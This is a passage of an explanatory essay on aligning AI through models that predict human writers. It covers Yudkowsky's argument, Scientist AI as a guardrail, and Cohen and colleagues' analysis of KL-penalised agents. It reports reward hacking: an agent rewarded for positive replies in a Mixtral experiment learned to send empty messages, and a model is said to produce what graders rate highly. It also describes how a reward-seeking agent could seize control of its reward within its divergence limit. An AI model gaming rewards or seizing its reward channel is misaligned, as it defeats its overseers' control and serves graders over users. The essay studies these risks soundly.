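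The ceiling still limits what is safe to ask of a predictor, but the method has two things in its favour. First, base models are improving again, and thezvi sees a huge gain in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Second, reward training is hardest to apply where success is hard to define, such as in choosing a research direction, and predicted experts might be most useful for that kind of work. To find out, researchers would need to compare a strong base model that predicts an expert with a reward-trained model on the same questions of judgement.

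The hope of using one generation of models to help align the next has partly come true. Developers use models to speed up their research, but those models are reward-trained agents rather than predictions of people.

### Predicting a writer and being one

The predicted author is limited to human ability, but the predictor can become more intelligent than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being that writer. One of his examples uses hashes, which are short codes that are easy to compute from a text but impractical to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to reverse each hash to predict the text that follows it.

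To a lesser degree, ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A scientist writing a paper only has to report how an experiment came out, while a model has to predict the result. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict as it reads. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict, since predicting someone's next mistake requires a detailed understanding of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that models are being trained on a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

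His critics agreed that the task has no limit at human level but questioned how much this shows about real models. One compared the task to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games without doing anything difficult. Another critic argued that a model with limited computing power would not use it to predict people's random errors.

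The most useful reply raised the question of whether a model's best thinking happens inside it, as it works out what people will say, or in the human reasoning it predicts. Suppose a model forecasts the outcome of a news story directly, and then forecasts it by predicting how a person would reason about it step by step. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps of thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do in people. The respondent expected direct prediction to do better in some respects, because a model has picked up a lot about news stories that no person knows. But for most economically important tasks, the respondent expected copying human steps to work best. A near-perfect predictor would gain little from copying them, but AI could transform the world long before anyone built one.

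If this reply is right, a user who asks only for human work gives up little of what the model can do. But if models do most of their thinking in non-human ways, predicting humans leaves much of the models' ability unused, and other developers will look for ways to use it. The success of reward training in fields with checkable answers suggests that the second possibility holds there.

A chess example from the same discussion shows how predicted humans can do better than real ones. A critic supposed that a model trained only on human games would learn to play like a human champion, and so lose to a chess program. Another participant replied that some game records name the winner before the moves. A user could begin a record by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play White better than any human.

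Suppose a champion finds the best move 90 percent of the time. The chance of doing so 40 times in a row is about 1.5 percent. Conditioning on such a game gives play that the champion could manage on a very lucky day but not reliably. Conditioning only on a win for White is weaker, because Black may have blundered. If the user asks for moves that no person would ever find, the predictor should infer that a chess program played them. Conditioning can therefore combine the best human play in one game, but it is still limited to moves a person could find.

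### Human flaws

Work below the ceiling is useful only if the predicted people are safe to rely on. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good copy would not take over the world, but that covers only the worst outcome. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn more broadly that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation. Their earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), applies this warning to deceit as well.

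A defender of the proposal can reply that predicting a liar is different from lying. A strict predictor that writes a frightened character's letter is not trying to save itself. This reply is strongest when the output is a research report that people read critically, and weakest when a program carries out whatever the predicted person decides. A predicted researcher might also realise, like the imagined Bill Gates, that a model is predicting them, and then care more about surviving than finishing the report.

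Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a more general case against modelling humans in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). One of their reasons is that it makes a system's work harder to check. If a system that knows nothing about people designs a bridge and engineers approve it, their approval is independent evidence that the design is good. If the system can model the engineers, their approval is weaker evidence, because the design may merely look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on systems that do useful technical work without modelling people, though they accepted that this would be difficult.

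A language model cannot meet this standard, since almost everything it learns from is human writing. Removing AI-written text from the data makes the proportion of human writing even higher. Users can recover some independence by testing the work against something other than human opinion, such as an experiment or a proof checker. That helps less with a proposed research strategy, which people have to judge by reading it.

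Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised a different concern about human judgement in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). He compared people to machine learning systems that work well on familiar data and fail on unfamiliar data. Human values and judgement developed in ordinary circumstances, and they may fail when people suddenly gain great power or have to evaluate arguments unlike any they have met.

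The human ceiling assumes a group that spends five years in perfect conditions working on a problem that may decide humanity's future. Few groups have ever done this. Such a group might become overconfident, or its members might talk one another into a mistake. The predictor also has little data on such groups, so it could predict their work incorrectly, adding its own errors to any the real people would have made.

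Predicting shorter projects in more ordinary settings would reduce both risks, but some of the work could not be done this way. Users could also ask several predicted groups separately and look for disagreement, although groups with the same blind spot would agree. The best reply to concerns about predicted people is that someone has to make decisions about powerful AI in any case, and real researchers make them under pressure from competitors. Predicted researchers with time to think could do better, though they would still have human faults.

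### A predictor of truths

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which avoids predicting what a human author would write. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would consider several competing theories and report its uncertainty instead of committing to one explanation. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the approach.

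Given a doctor's claim that a drug is safe, a text predictor would estimate what the doctor will write next, while a Scientist AI would treat the claim as evidence about the drug and about the doctor, who may be mistaken or paid by the manufacturer. It would then answer a question about the drug itself. Such an answer has no predicted author, so it is not limited to human ability, and an unusually good answer does not imply that an AI wrote it.

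Bengio and colleagues also propose using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was too high. Developers could then use agents more capable than humans without fully trusting them.

The diamond in the vault illustrates the difficulty. Training data contain what people said and what instruments recorded, but nobody can label the facts that both missed. A system that learned to estimate what a well-informed person would believe, rather than what is true, could score just as well on every question people can check. It would then be predicting people again in the cases where the difference between belief and truth matters most. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on honest predictors tries to rule this out by how it represents claims,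 but it doesn't give a finished algorithm. Published probabilities could also be self-fulfilling, as a forecast of a bank run can be.

### Keeping an agent close to a human imitator

Training a model with rewards, plus a KL penalty for departing from its base model, is another way to seek more than human ability while keeping some of the safety of imitation. If the penalty is too weak, the model may learn to do whatever earns a high score from its grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

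*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, gives two reasons why the penalty might not control a very capable agent. The first is that an agent can be close to an imitator without being close to the person imitated. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.5 percent to an action that the person never takes, an agent that takes it 0.5 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

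The second reason concerns new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs programs for predicting the person by the universal prior, which favours shorter ones. Each of these programs has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event *E* first happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Before *E*, both programs fit the data equally well. The second is longer by only a limited number of bits, Δ, so the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

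A reward-seeking agent can exploit that weight. After *E*, it can earn almost the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, stays below

Δ = K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*v*ξ) + *d*

Each K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. *U* is the agent's measure of success, *v*ξ is a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and *d* is a small constant. If Δ were 30 bits, the total penalty would be about 21 in the units used for the other penalties here. An agent allowed an average divergence of 0.01 per token would have a total allowance of that size after about 2,100 tokens. If the surest way to get the most reward is to seize control of the reward, the agent can then do so within its limit, even though the people it was constrained to resemble never would.

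More training data helps very little. It affects the bound only because events with short descriptions gradually stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

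Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned that an empty message often got an empty reply. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because each conversation had a fixed length, short turns left room for more replies.

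A limit of 10 allows an agent to always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering with silence when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent moved further from real people than from the model of them. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the base model's conversations better than the agent's 85 percent of the time with the lower limit and 89 percent with the higher one. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total limit, because most of the agent's departure from the base model came in its first few replies.

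The experiment showed an agent turning an unlikely but simple pattern in a base model into its normal behaviour. A user who conditions on something very unlikely takes a similar risk, since both the agent and the user select for explanations that the predictor has not ruled out. However, a silent teacher is very different from an AI that seizes control of its reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. Cohen and colleagues also say that the experiment did not test their claim that the most rewarding behaviour tends to be simple.

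The remedy replaces the ordinary imitator with the cautious learner that asks for help. As long as the learner still considers the correct model of the person plausible, it never makes an action more likely than the person would. Any limit on an agent's divergence from the learner therefore also holds for its divergence from the person.

Nobody yet knows how to build this learner for a language model. Comparing several imitators might approximate it, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues would rely on that only if there were strong reasons to think the imitators covered every important possibility. Even an exact version would limit what an agent could achieve, because the best solutions may include some that no person would try. Cohen and colleagues still expect it to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".
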